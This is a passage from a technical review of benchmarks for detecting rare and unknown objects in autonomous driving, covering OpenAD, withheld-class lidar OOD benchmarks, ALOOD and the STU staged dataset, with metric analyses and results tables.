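People annotated 6,597 corner cases in this way. With the 13,164 common objects from the original labels, OpenAD has 19,761 objects in 206 classes, compared with 34 in CODA. Some corner cases are unusual forms of common objects, such as cars with open doors and motorcycles under rain covers. Others include cement blocks, open manhole covers and tangled wires. Only 212 scenes are at night and 65 in rain.

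A conversion toolkit puts the scenes and boxes from all five datasets into one format, so a tester doesn't have to write separate software for each arrangement of cameras and lidar. Each object has five flags, one per dataset, that mark its class as "seen" if that dataset has a label for it and "unseen" if not. Xia and colleagues count 1,541 unseen objects for a detector trained on Argoverse 2, 5,022 for nuScenes and 10,165 for KITTI. At least 1,575 of the 6,597 corner cases therefore count as seen for a detector trained on nuScenes.

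### Are these CODA's scenes?

OpenAD takes 1,057 scenes from ONCE, 309 from KITTI, 134 from nuScenes, and 250 each from Waymo and Argoverse 2. The first three counts exactly match those of CODA's original set, so OpenAD probably reuses CODA's scenes, although Xia and colleagues don't say so.

Xia and colleagues call OpenAD "inspired by" CODA in the first version of the paper but omit the phrase from the published version. In an open review of the first version, Zhenglin Li (2024) asked for a more detailed comparison with CODA. In that version, Xia and colleagues give a different reason for the large share of ONCE, writing that the other four datasets come from major American cities and resemble each other, although one of the four, KITTI, is from Karlsruhe, Germany.

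Two details don't fit the idea that the scenes are the same. Xia and colleagues place 101 of their nuScenes scenes in Boston, but Li and colleagues list Singapore for theirs. The OpenAD team also says it kept the original labels of common objects, which most ONCE scans don't have. Perhaps the team replaced some scenes, or one of the descriptions is wrong.

If the scenes are the same, the language model chose at most a quarter of OpenAD, and the rest misses whatever CODA's search missed. The new 3D boxes and class names would still be valuable, but OpenAD would not be an independent check on results from CODA.

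### How a prediction earns credit

A prediction on OpenAD has to match an annotated object in both position and name. In 2D, Xia and colleagues compare positions by box overlap, using COCO's ten IoU thresholds. In 3D, they follow nuScenes and measure the distance between the two box centres, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Centre distance is less strict than overlap for small objects. If the predicted box for a 30-centimetre cone is 40 centimetres off, it doesn't overlap the true box, but it is still accurate enough for a car to steer around the cone.

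Names need a flexible rule because some detectors answer in free text, and "trash can" and "dustbin" should both be right. CLIP's text encoder turns the predicted name and the annotated name into vectors u and v, and the score is their cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The name similarity must reach a threshold of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In 3D, combining these with the position thresholds gives 12 pairs. AP and AR are averages over all 12, calculated from a detector's 300 most confident boxes.

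Suppose a detector places a dog 1.5 metres from its true position and calls it an "animal", and CLIP gives the two names a similarity of 0.8. The box passes two of the four distance thresholds and two of the three name-similarity thresholds, so it matches in 4 of the 12 combinations and counts as a third of a found object in the recall.

The loosest distance threshold, 4 metres, is wider than most traffic lanes, so a predicted box in the middle of the lane could count as a match for a dog on the pavement. OpenAD's metrics also ignore heading errors. They include the average position and size errors of matched boxes, but the headings are aligned before sizes are compared. A detector could get an overturned truck's heading wrong by 90 degrees without lowering its score, although the truck might then appear to block one lane instead of two.

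*Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) criticises the usual tests of open-vocabulary detectors for measuring only how well a model fits a list of classes the user wrote in advance. OpenAD partly avoids this problem because Xia and colleagues keep most of the class names secret. They gave the open-vocabulary detectors only the common classes of the five datasets and two catch-all phrases, "object that affects traffic" and "others". The drawback is that a detector may box a cement block correctly but have no suitable name for it.

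OpenAD also reports four recalls to separate the effect of unfamiliar surroundings from that of unfamiliar objects. They cover seen and unseen classes, each in scenes from the training dataset and from outside it. All four require a name similarity of 0.9.

### The baseline and the ensemble

Driving scenes with 3D labels are far scarcer than photographs with captions. Xia and colleagues therefore use an existing 2D detector to recognize objects and train only a converter from 2D boxes to 3D boxes. The 2D detector is either YOLO-World, which needs a list of class names, or GenerateU, which generates its own.

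For each 2D box, a small network estimates the depth at every cell of a grid over the object. Lidar points that fall on the object can correct these estimates. The depths and the camera's parameters are then used to place each cell in 3D space, creating an artificial point cloud. One branch of the converter processes these points, another processes the image and depth map, and a final network combines their outputs to predict the 3D box. Training on the ten nuScenes classes took just over 20 hours on four GPUs.

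The ensemble merges the baseline's boxes with those of a closed-set detector, which Xia and colleagues call a specialised model. It first puts the two sets of confidence scores on a common scale. When two boxes overlap strongly and have similar names, it keeps only the one with the higher score.

All 3D detectors in the table were trained on nuScenes. The last four columns give the separate recalls, and all figures are percentages.

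| Detector | Type and sensors | AP | AR | Seen, nuScenes | Unseen, nuScenes | Seen, elsewhere | Unseen, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseBEV (larger version) | Specialised, camera | 7.6 | 16.9 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| BEVFormer v2 | Specialised, camera | 14.6 | 33.1 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 27.2 | 0.1 |
| CenterPoint | Specialised, lidar | 13.8 | 26.8 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion | Specialised, both | 15.6 | 33.5 | 59.9 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
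| Find n' Propagate | Open-vocabulary, lidar | 8.9 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 10.8 | 23.4 | 7.5 |
| Baseline with YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary, both | 15.5 | 36.1 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Baseline with GenerateU | Free text, both | 15.1 | 34.5 | 14.5 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 17.0 |
| GenerateU baseline + BEVFusion | Ensemble, both | 16.3 | 48.3 | 64.8 | 10.6 | 39.1 | 16.9 |

### Unfamiliar roads cost as much as unfamiliar objects

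The scoring makes zeros almost automatic for specialised detectors on unseen classes. A detector that boxes a dog but calls it a pedestrian fails the name threshold, so a zero doesn't mean that it missed the dog. On CODA, closed-set detectors boxed a few percent of the novel objects under wrong names. OpenAD has no score that ignores names, so its results don't show how many objects from unseen classes these detectors boxed in the right place.

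The recalls on seen classes, meaning cars, pedestrians and other classes that both detectors learned, are more informative. BEVFusion finds 59.9% of these objects in nuScenes scenes but only 20.6% elsewhere, and SparseBEV drops from 61.4% to 7.1%. In most cases, 3D detectors trained only on nuScenes lose well over half their recall on these classes elsewhere. The CODA experiments had no such control for a change of roads and sensors.

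The loss outside nuScenes is probably not mainly due to harder objects, because Find n' Propagate and the baseline with GenerateU both do better on seen classes outside nuScenes than inside it. The loss is smaller in 2D, where Co-DETR, the best specialised 2D detector, drops from 45.4% to 26.1%. A smaller loss in 2D would be expected if a change of sensors affects estimates of distance and size most.

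The best system reaches only 17% on unseen classes. It must have drawn boxes around some of the objects it fails to match but given them unsuitable names, though Xia and colleagues don't report how many. Estimating depth is clearly a large part of the difficulty. With GenerateU and an existing depth model, the first version of the baseline had an AR of 12.9% from the camera alone and 23.3% with lidar. Replacing that depth model with a small network trained as part of the converter raised the figure to 34.5%. The 2D detector was the same throughout.

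The comparison with Find n' Propagate is somewhat unfair to the older method, because it uses only lidar at test time, while the baseline has both lidar and a camera. During training, Find n' Propagate finds 3D boxes for new classes by searching the point cloud around 2D detections.

The overall AR also counts many objects with inexact names. At a name similarity of 0.9, BEVFusion finds no unseen objects, which are a quarter of the total. Even if nuScenes scenes contained a fifth of all seen objects, its overall recall at that threshold would be only about 21%. Its AR of 33.5% is an average over three name thresholds, so its recall at the two looser ones must be about 40%. Roughly half of the objects it finds at those thresholds therefore have names that fail the strict test. Some of these names may be reasonable, such as "car" for a van. Others may just be words that CLIP scores as similar.

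### More recall, little more precision

Open-vocabulary detectors find rare objects at the cost of many wrong boxes. The 2D results show the cost most clearly:

| 2D detector | Type | AP | AR | Unseen, nuScenes | Unseen, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary | 8.5 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| YOLO-World v2 | Open-vocabulary | 10.2 | 23.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| GenerateU | Free text | 9.8 | 21.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
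| Co-DETR (larger version) | Specialised | 16.2 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| YOLO-World v2 + Co-DETR | Ensemble | 16.9 | 34.4 | 10.1 | 7.2 |

Grounding DINO's recall is nearly the same as Co-DETR's, but its AP is about half as high. Xia and colleagues found that open-world models often box things that have nothing to do with driving, such as the sky, or return several boxes for parts of one object.

As on CODA, some boxes counted as wrong are correct detections of unlabelled objects, such as roadside trees. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025), which trains detectors to find objects of any kind, relies mainly on recall for the same reason.

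The ensemble is meant to combine the precision of one kind of detector with the range of the other. Adding the GenerateU baseline to BEVFusion raises AR from 33.5% to 48.3%, but AP only from 15.6% to 16.3%. If AP is the plain area under the precision-recall curve, and merging leaves the most confident boxes in place, then the gain of 0.7 points of area is spread over almost 15 points of recall. Precision over that stretch would average about 5%, or 19 wrong boxes for every correct one. Adding wrong boxes at the bottom of the confidence ranking never lowers AP, so a stable AP doesn't mean that there are few false alarms.

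Most of the additional recall is also on seen classes rather than rare objects. The ensemble finds about as many unseen objects as the baseline alone. Its largest gain is on seen classes outside nuScenes, where BEVFusion finds 20.6%, the baseline 26.5% and the two together 39.1%. The two detectors evidently miss different cars and pedestrians on unfamiliar roads, which is a good reason to combine them. But as on CODA, no score measures how many rare objects would remain above a usable confidence threshold.

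### Results since the first version

The ensemble gets the highest scores in the OpenAD paper, an AP of 19.7% and an AR of 53.4%, when its converter is trained on Waymo and KITTI as well as nuScenes. Xia and colleagues trained the converter only on common classes, so the gain doesn't come from labels for rare objects. It comes partly from testing on more familiar data, because 693 of the 2,000 scenes belong to datasets that the converter trained on, up from 134 with nuScenes alone.

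OpenAD also has a public challenge on EvalAI, a website that scores submitted predictions. Several newer 3D detectors were tested on other datasets. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (2025) uses nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and *3D-MOOD* (2025), a camera-only method, uses Argoverse 2 and the indoor dataset ScanNet. *LocateAnything3D* (2026) has a vision-language model write out 3D boxes as text and reports an AP of 38.9% on Omni3D, a combination of indoor and outdoor datasets, 14 points above the previous best. That suggests rapid progress in 3D detection from single images, but Omni3D does not test corner cases, and its AP cannot be converted into an OpenAD score.

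Like OpenAD's results, two other 2026 papers suggest that finding an unfamiliar object in an image is now often easier than placing a reliable 3D box around it. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) found that most existing open-vocabulary results on nuScenes depended heavily on how well a method generates boxes, which obscured how well it names the objects in them. *NOVA* (2026) tracks objects from frame to frame, using boxes from Find n' Propagate. On novel classes, its main tracking score was below −100, where 100 is perfect, because the boxes contained so many errors.

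### What a language model lets in

In the first step, the model is asked about objects without a box, and people look only at the scenes for which it answers yes. An overturned truck that the original annotators labelled is therefore not a reason to select a scene. OpenAD still includes cars with open doors, perhaps because people added them in scenes selected for another object. The question also selects different scenes in each dataset. For example, a cone without a box can lead to a Waymo scene being selected, but the same cone would have a box in nuScenes.

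The model can also miss an object by failing to recognise it. Xia and colleagues report that current models have difficulty with open manholes and fallen wires, and tend to name a nearby object instead, even when prompted to reconsider. In those tests, a box already marked the object and the models only had to name it. Noticing a manhole without a box is presumably harder. If the model answers no, the scene is dropped, and nobody has published a count of the corner cases lost this way.

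The published accuracy figures therefore measure how well the model names objects, not how well it chooses scenes. The team compared GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and InternVL 1.5 on 30 difficult images, with five attempts each. InternVL did best, at about 65%, and it named about 90% of objects correctly over the whole dataset. The 90% is a preliminary assessment by the people correcting the names, who may have accepted any reasonable answer. For comparison, *ADAM* (2025), which uses a language model to name unknown objects without a list of classes, correctly named 61.3% of the boxes in COCO's everyday photographs. People checked every name in OpenAD, so model errors matter less for the labels than for the choice of scenes.

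This kind of selection probably favours detectors trained on similar data. A multimodal model picks out things that are common in captioned web images, and YOLO-World and GenerateU were trained on such images too. Objects that all of these models miss will rarely enter the benchmark, so the scores may overestimate how well these detectors find rare objects in general. COPG has the opposite bias, because it discards objects that a strong closed-set detector already finds.

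InternVL could have a more direct advantage if OpenAD is used to test multimodal models, as Xia and colleagues suggest, because it wrote the first draft of the class names. They suspect InternVL beat the other two models because it had trained on more driving data, which might include images from the public datasets OpenAD draws from.

If 1,500 of the scenes come from CODA, the language model chose only the other 500, from Waymo and Argoverse 2, so the bias can't be very large. People also drew all the 2D boxes, so an object the model overlooked could still get a box if the model had flagged something else in the scene. Separate scores for those 500 scenes would show whether web-trained detectors do better on scenes that a language model selected.

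## Lidar benchmarks that withhold labelled classes

On OpenAD, detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar roads as well as on unfamiliar objects. A withheld-class benchmark leaves some labelled classes out of training, so that only the objects change while the roads and the sensor stay the same. Its builders don't have to search for unusual objects and need hardly any new annotation, because the original dataset already includes 3D boxes for the withheld classes.

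Cen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set 3D Object Detection*, tested a lidar detector on two datasets by withholding some labelled classes from training. With KITTI, they trained on cars, pedestrians and cyclists and withheld vans and trucks, leaving 1,255 unknown objects for testing. With UDI, which contains scans from an industrial park, they withheld golf carts and forklifts, leaving 600 unknown objects. In one UDI scan, an ordinary detector mistook a golf cart for two pedestrians and a cyclist.

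The KITTI version is not a very demanding test, since vans and cars look much alike in lidar data, but there were few other classes to withhold. *HD-OOD3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2024) reports only three to five labelled classes each in KITTI, ONCE and Waymo.

### Objects pasted into KITTI scans

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) decided against withholding classes, partly because of the shortage of classes and partly because a detector might not box the withheld objects at all. They wanted to study only objects that a detector boxes by mistake, such as a bike rack classified as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86. A car acting on this detection might brake hard or swerve.

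Huang and colleagues call an object out of distribution (OOD) for a detector if it lies outside the training distribution of the foreground classes, which are the classes the detector should find. They limit the definition to foreground classes because detectors also train on background, which includes every object outside their classes, so strictly speaking nothing is OOD for them. Under this definition, both a traffic cone and a cyclist with a dog on his back are OOD.

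Their unknown objects came from four sources:

- CARLA, a driving simulator
- objects that KITTI's usual evaluation ignores
- background objects in KITTI that the detector had taken for pedestrians, such as potted plants, bike racks and signs
- unusual vehicles from Waymo, such as scooters and excavators

Software pasted the lidar points of one such object into a KITTI scan, at its original distance but in a random direction. It kept the result only if the detector, PointPillars, detected the object with a confidence above 0.3. Every unknown object in the test therefore has a predicted box, and missed objects are explicitly out of scope.

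The table gives AUROC in percent for four of the methods they compared.

| Method | Simulated | Ignored in KITTI | Taken for pedestrians | Waymo vehicles | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 96.0 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| Normalizing flows | 93.6 | 85.8 | 91.7 | 85.4 | 90.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.3 | 86.3 | 72.5 | 88.3 | 83.8 |
| Mutual information | 45.0 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 67.5 | 60.5 |

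The first method treats a box as suspect when the detector's class prediction is uncertain. Normalizing flows estimate how common the detector's internal features for the box are among known objects, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far those features lie from a typical member of each class. Mutual information measures how much the detector's predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. On simulated objects, it does worse than random guessing.

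No method is best on all four sources. Class probability works very well on simulated objects but much less well on the plants and bike racks, to which the detector had assigned high probabilities. Almost any of the first three methods could therefore rank first on a benchmark with only one kind of unknown object.

### The nuScenes OOD benchmark

A real object blocks the laser and leaves a gap in the points behind it, but a pasted object leaves no such shadow. Its reflections may also differ in strength from those of the points around it. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, worried that a method could use these clues to score well and then fail on real objects. Huang and colleagues had adjusted the reflection strengths, and they defended the missing shadows by arguing that detectors are already trained on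 pasted objects, which are commonly used to enlarge datasets. That is a good reason to think the detector tolerates such objects, but an OOD score might still respond to these clues.

Kösel and colleagues therefore went back to withheld classes, using nuScenes. The official detection test there covers ten classes, but the annotators also boxed rarer things, which the test ignores as "void". Nine of these void classes became the unknowns. The validation set contains 4,513 of them:

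| Unknown class | Objects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pushable or pullable objects (carts, wheeled bins) | 3,332 | 74% |
| Debris | 620 | 14% |
| Bicycle rack | 274 | 6% |
| Stroller | 131 | 3% |
| Police vehicle | 73 | 2% |
| Animal | 37 | 1% |
| Ambulance | 30 | 1% |
| Personal mobility device | 16 | under 1% |
| Wheelchair | 0 | – |

The overall score on this benchmark mostly reflects how well a detector finds carts and bins. The counts also include the same object once for every labelled frame it appears in. Each 20-second scene has about 40 labelled frames, so all 37 animal labels could belong to the same animal.

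The known objects are the ten official classes, including cars (80,004), pedestrians (34,347) and bicycles (2,381). The ten class counts add up to 187,528, but the paper gives a total of 204,528. With either total, known objects outnumber unknown ones by more than forty to one.

Kösel and colleagues removed every training frame that contains a withheld object, about 35% of the data. If they had deleted only the labels, the detector could have learned to treat carts as background. Mean AP on the known classes fell only slightly, from 55.6% to 54.1%.

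Scoring then works as follows:

1. CenterPoint, a lidar detector that first marks object centres on a map seen from above, returns its boxes.
2. A box matches a labelled object if their centres, seen from above, are less than half a metre apart.
3. A matched box counts as ID or OOD according to the label of its object.
4. The OOD method gives each matched box a score, from which the evaluation computes AUROC and FPR95.

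The calculation excludes boxes that match no object, as well as objects without a matching box. ID is the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of unknown boxes classified as known. A third measure, AUPR-E, is the area under the precision-recall curve with unknown boxes as the positive class.

| Method | FPR95 (lower is better) | AUROC | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 63.0 | 85.1 | 7.9 |
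| Highest class probability | 44.6 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| ODIN | 48.6 | 87.8 | 11.1 |
| Energy | 73.8 | 82.2 | 5.3 |
| Normalizing flows | 85.9 | 67.0 | 3.0 |
| Scorer trained on rescaled objects | 37.0 | 89.0 | 24.7 |

ODIN flattens the class probabilities before taking the highest, and the energy score is the one ORE used on camera images. The last row is the team's own method, a small network that takes CenterPoint's internal features, box and class scores as input and adds about 2 milliseconds per scan. It needs examples of unknown objects for training, which the team makes by distorting known ones. Each of an object's three dimensions either shrinks to 10–50% of its original size or grows to 150–300%, so a truck might become long, low and very thin.

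The new scorer ties on AUROC with the highest class probability, a score that needs no training, and does better on the other two measures. Even so, its AUPR-E of 24.7% means that, averaged along the curve, about three in four of the boxes it flags are ordinary road users.

Normalizing flows did best overall in the KITTI study and worst here, with large differences between training runs. The two studies used different detectors, sensors and objects, so it is unclear which difference caused the change in ranking. The ranking of OOD methods on one benchmark seems to be weak evidence of their ranking on another.

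### Rejecting a box and finding an object

All of these scores concern boxes that the detector has already drawn. Rejecting a wrong label is useful because the planner need not predict that a "pedestrian" will step into the road when it may be something else. The planner should still treat the box as an obstacle, and deleting the box would be worse than leaving the wrong label on it. A system can be very good at rejecting wrong labels and still fail to find objects for which the detector drew no box.

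Soum-Fontez and colleagues measured how many objects the calculation included. On nuScenes, with the same unknown classes, CenterPoint produced a matching box for 45.0% of the known objects and 12.9% of the unknown ones. A box counted as a match if its confidence was at least 0.3 and its centre was within two metres of the object's centre.

The scorer trained on rescaled objects has an AUROC of 89% and flags 63% of the unknown boxes when it keeps 95% of the known ones. If that rate held for the 12.9% of unknown objects that the detector boxes, the system would box and flag roughly 8% of all unknown objects. The two papers match boxes differently, so the 8% could be off by a fair amount, but not by enough to make the AUROC a good guide to the share of unknown objects found.

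The second benchmark that Soum-Fontez and colleagues built, which uses Argoverse 2, shows this more clearly. They withheld 11 rare classes, including dogs, strollers, wheelchairs and school buses, which together have 28,271 objects in the validation set. They kept the detector and the OOD scorer fixed and changed only the evaluation settings. The last column of the table is the share of unknown objects with a matched box, multiplied by the share of those boxes that the scorer flags at the 95% threshold.

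| Minimum confidence | Maximum centre distance | Unknown objects with a matched box | AUROC | Unknown objects boxed and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tested | 2 m | 38.9% | 84.9 | 14.5% |
| Lowest tested | 0.5 m | 22.8% | 91.0 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 2 m | 26.2% | 88.6 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 m | 14.4% | 92.3 | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 11.7% | 91.4 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 93.6 | 5.1% |

The detector finds the fewest unknown objects at the setting with the best AUROC and the most at the setting with the worst. Raising the confidence limit removes boxes from the test, presumably those hardest to classify, so the score on the remaining boxes improves. Tuning a detector for AUROC alone could therefore make it miss more unknown objects.

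Some of the extra matches at two metres are probably wrong. For example, a person pushing a stroller walks well within two metres of it, so the person's box could match the stroller. The figures are also optimistic because this scorer had trained on labelled examples of the unknown classes.

Without those labels it does worse. Training on rescaled objects gives an AUROC of 77.2% on Argoverse 2, barely above the 76.6% from the detector's own confidence. Soum-Fontez and colleagues instead use as examples of unknowns the detector's five most confident boxes in each scan that overlap no known object, which gives 81.9%. ODIN, which needs no examples of unknown objects, reaches 85.9%. The rescaling method did best on nuScenes, but it scores well below ODIN on Argoverse 2, where the unknown classes are more varied.

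Soum-Fontez and colleagues ask later researchers to account for the base detector's recall and report the matching settings. That seems like a minimum, since AUROC can't be interpreted without this information.

### ALOOD compares lidar features with sentences

Most of the nuScenes team's next method, published in 2026, replaces the distorted objects with language. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, use CLIP's text encoder. The method leaves the detector unchanged and works in four steps:

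1. For each box, it takes CenterPoint's features at the box centre, mixes in a small summary of the whole scan, and adds the box's position, size and heading.
2. A single linear layer converts the result into a vector v with as many numbers as one of CLIP's text vectors.
3. In training, CLIP converts a sentence such as "This object is a car" into a vector for each known object. Some sentences also give the object's position and dimensions. Training pulls v towards the sentences for its own class and away from the others.
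4. At test time, ALOOD compares v with ten stored sentence vectors t_i, one for each known class.

The final score is

s = |v| × max cos(v, t_i)

where the maximum runs over the ten classes, and a low score means unknown. Suppose a car's vector has length 10 and a similarity of 0.8 to the car sentence, while a dog's has length 6 and a similarity of at most 0.4 to any sentence. The car scores 8 and the dog 2.4, so a threshold of 5 would flag the dog.

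The method does not need to be given the word "dog", which is an advantage over the open-vocabulary detectors tested on OpenAD, but this also limits what the language model can contribute. The score is the largest value of v · t_i / |t_i|, as in an ordinary linear classifier with CLIP's ten sentence vectors as its fixed weights. Whatever CLIP has learned about dogs affects the score only through the relative positions of its vectors for classes such as cars, cones and pedestrians.

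Kösel and colleagues tested ALOOD on the nuScenes OOD benchmark with two versions of CenterPoint. One divides space into small blocks (voxels) and the other into vertical columns (pillars).

| Method | Voxels: FPR95 | Voxels: AUROC | Pillars: FPR95 | Pillars: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 44.6 | 88.9 | 46.0 | 90.4 |
| Scorer trained on rescaled objects | 37.0 | 89.0 | 66.7 | 84.2 |
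| ALOOD | 37.3 | 90.2 | 38.8 | 91.2 |

With the voxel-based detector, ALOOD's AUROC is 1.2 points better than the older scorer's, but its FPR95 is 0.3 points worse and its AUPR-E is lower, at 21.5% against 24.7%. With the pillar-based detector, it far outperforms the older scorer, mainly because that scorer does badly there. Compared with using the highest class probability as the score, ALOOD improves AUROC by less than a point and FPR95 by about 7 points. Its main strengths are that it works about equally well with both detectors and needs no artificial examples of unknown objects.

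Much of the improvement seems to come from the geometry of the boxes. Without the box's position, size and heading as input, FPR95 with voxels rises from 37.3% to 46.4%, slightly worse than scoring by the highest class probability. Leaving these details out of the sentences raises it by only 1.3 points. Three quarters of the unknowns in this benchmark are carts and bins, so a predicted "pedestrian" with the wrong proportions is a strong clue that the object is unknown. The paper doesn't test ordinary learned class vectors in place of CLIP's, so it doesn't show how much the language itself adds.

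### Looking for objects without a box

ALOOD cannot detect a cart if CenterPoint didn't draw a box around it. Several other methods search the lidar scan directly. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trains a network to group lidar points into objects, including objects of unknown classes.

Cen and colleagues combine such grouping with a detector. They train the detector to place the features of each known class near a fixed point, far from the points of the other classes. The features of unknown objects tend to fall in the middle of these points. When a box's features fall there, the method picks one lidar point inside the box, adds neighbouring points that appear to belong to the same object, and fits a new box around the group. This can replace the three wrong boxes on the golf cart with a single box of the right size. But because the search starts from a box,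 the method still misses any object for which the detector produced no box.

He, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* that detectors trained to find "any object" work well indoors but often miss unknown objects in traffic, because they fit too closely to the labelled classes and treat everything else as background. To address this, they train a lidar network that learns from the position and shape of boxes and is not penalised for detecting unlabelled objects. They then use its best proposals as training labels for a camera detector.

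*Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* trains a detector on KITTI using only the car labels, withholding pedestrians and cyclists. The method uses SAM, a model that cuts photographs into segments, to find other objects in the training images. It reaches an AP of 66.8% at moderate difficulty, compared with 65.7% for the best ordinary detector trained on cars. That AP pools all three classes, and cars are by far the most common, so the 1.1-point gain is weak evidence of how many pedestrians the method found. The paper reports recall on novel classes separately for indoor scenes but not for KITTI. SAM's training images presumably included many people, so pedestrians were withheld only from the lidar labels.

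### How unknown are the withheld classes?

Withheld classes have several advantages over other sources of rare objects. They provide thousands of labelled examples with real lidar shadows and reflections. Known and unknown objects also appear in the same scan, so a method that flags everything as unknown produces false positives on the known objects. Few tests are better for comparing two OOD scores on the same detector.

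The withheld classes are less convincing as unknowns, because someone anticipated each one and wrote annotation instructions for it. Carts, bins and bicycle racks are common in cities, as are the motorcycles in BDD-Anomaly, the camera counterpart. A good score is therefore evidence of how a detector handles common objects that lack a label, and much weaker evidence of how it handles a mattress or a fallen load.

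Some of the classes also make poor unknowns for a lidar sensor. A police car has nearly the same shape as any other car, and mistaking it for an ordinary car doesn't matter for avoiding a collision. Yet the nuScenes benchmark requires the OOD method to reject the box. Police vehicles and ambulances make up only about 2% of its unknowns, but in Cen and colleagues' KITTI test, every unknown is a van or a truck.

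Whether the withheld objects stay in the training scans matters even more. If builders delete only the labels, the detector learns to treat objects such as carts as background, and a low score partly reflects the benchmark's design. He and colleagues leave the withheld objects in the training scans without labels because their method needs to find and learn from unlabelled objects. The automatic labelling that Soum-Fontez and colleagues propose also needs them there. Such a method has already trained on unlabelled examples of the test classes, so its score doesn't carry over to objects that first appear after the car is on the road.

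Kösel and colleagues avoid both problems for their nine classes by removing whole frames. This comes close to the rule in STU, the staged lidar dataset, that anomalies must not appear in the training data. Soum-Fontez and colleagues found that CenterPoint boxed few of the unknown objects, but they don't specify whether they trained it on the same reduced data. If they did, it boxed few of them even with those frames removed. Repeating the count after training with and without the removed frames would show how many missed detections come from learning carts as background and how many from not learning them as objects.

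## Objects placed on real roads and recorded with lidar: STU and DriveOSS

Staged datasets can include objects outside the classes that annotators anticipated, because researchers choose what to place on a real road. Lost and Found (2016), an early example, has 1,068 images of small obstacles on five streets, recorded from a car with a stereo camera but no lidar. Nekrasov and colleagues describe it as one of the first benchmarks for anomaly segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel or lidar point an anomaly score. Many later camera benchmarks build on its images. SOD, a later staged dataset, also has lidar scans, but from a sensor with only 16 beams.

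### How the STU team recorded its objects

STU (2025) combines a 128-beam lidar with eight cameras that cover 360 degrees around the car. It has 70 sequences with anomalies, and the team staged 68 of them on quiet, low-speed roads. One spotter stood at each end of the road, a third person put the object down, and a fourth drove at up to 50 km/h. If a vehicle approached, they stopped recording and removed the object. The other two come from several hours of ordinary driving, in which the team marked the moments when something lay on the road, such as a bucket on a highway.

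The staged objects include chairs, ladders, backpacks, pillows, stuffed animals, umbrellas and a surfboard. They are typically less than a metre high and return fewer than 50 lidar points on average.

To avoid the overlap they criticised in CODA, Nekrasov and colleagues had to choose objects that do not appear in the training data. STU's main training set is SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every lidar point. Its list of classes does not identify every kind of object in the data, because it has a catch-all class called "other-object", which models ignore in training. The team therefore looked through the objects in this class, and through the debris, carts and bins in nuScenes, and chose things that were not among them. The separation may not be perfect, since the staged objects include indoor garbage bins and the catch-all class includes outdoor ones.

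Annotators gave each point one of three labels: inlier, outlier or unlabelled. Unlabelled points, such as those on lamps and parking meters, don't affect the score. The team also checked what its first models flagged and moved any familiar but ignored objects into the unlabelled group. This is reasonable because a parking meter is not an anomaly, but it means the score leaves out some false alarms that a car would still have to deal with.

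The annotations extend to 150 metres, but STU's evaluation includes only points within 50 metres, because SemanticKITTI's labels end there. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers that distance in 1.8 seconds. The evaluation also excludes objects with fewer than five lidar points.

### Scoring points and scoring objects

In the nuScenes OOD benchmark, an object had no effect on AUROC if the detector drew no box around it. STU avoids this problem because every point gets a score, whether or not the model has recognised an object there. Anomalies are the positive class in STU, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary points wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous points.

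Pooling the points also has a drawback, because objects that return more points count for more. A chair close to the car may return 300 points, as many as 60 distant objects with five points each, so a model can detect 95% of the points while missing many of the objects.

STU therefore also scores whole objects. Software groups the flagged points, and a group matches an annotated object if the IoU of the two sets of points is above 0.5. Segmentation quality (SQ) is the average IoU of the matched pairs. Panoptic quality (PQ) and unknown quality (UQ) are then

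PQ = SQ × TP / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN)

UQ = SQ × TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose ten objects lie on the road and a model returns 30 groups of points, four of which match with an average IoU of 0.8. UQ is then 0.8 × 4/10 = 32%, and PQ is 0.8 × 4/(4 + 13 + 3) = 16%. If the model returns 300 groups with the same four matches, UQ stays at 32% but PQ drops to 2%.

UQ thus ignores false alarms. Nekrasov and colleagues report it because open-set research uses it, but they argue that a car also needs few false alarms, so they add PQ. Neither measure considers an object's distance or whether the car would hit it. Both also count an object as missed if the model flags only 40% of its points, although that might well be enough to make a car brake.

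### 58,000 false points for 48 true ones

Nekrasov and colleagues adapted five methods from image research to Mask4Former-3D, a lidar segmentation model. MaxLogit flags points whose highest class score is low. MC dropout runs part of the model 50 times with random connections switched off, and the deep ensemble combines three separately trained models. The void classifier learns the ignored training objects as an extra class. RbA ("rejected by all") flags points that the model assigns to no known class.

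| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Objects found | UQ | PQ | False objects per object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 61.51 | 82.37 | 0.11 | 2.3 | 2.14 | 1.86 | 57 |
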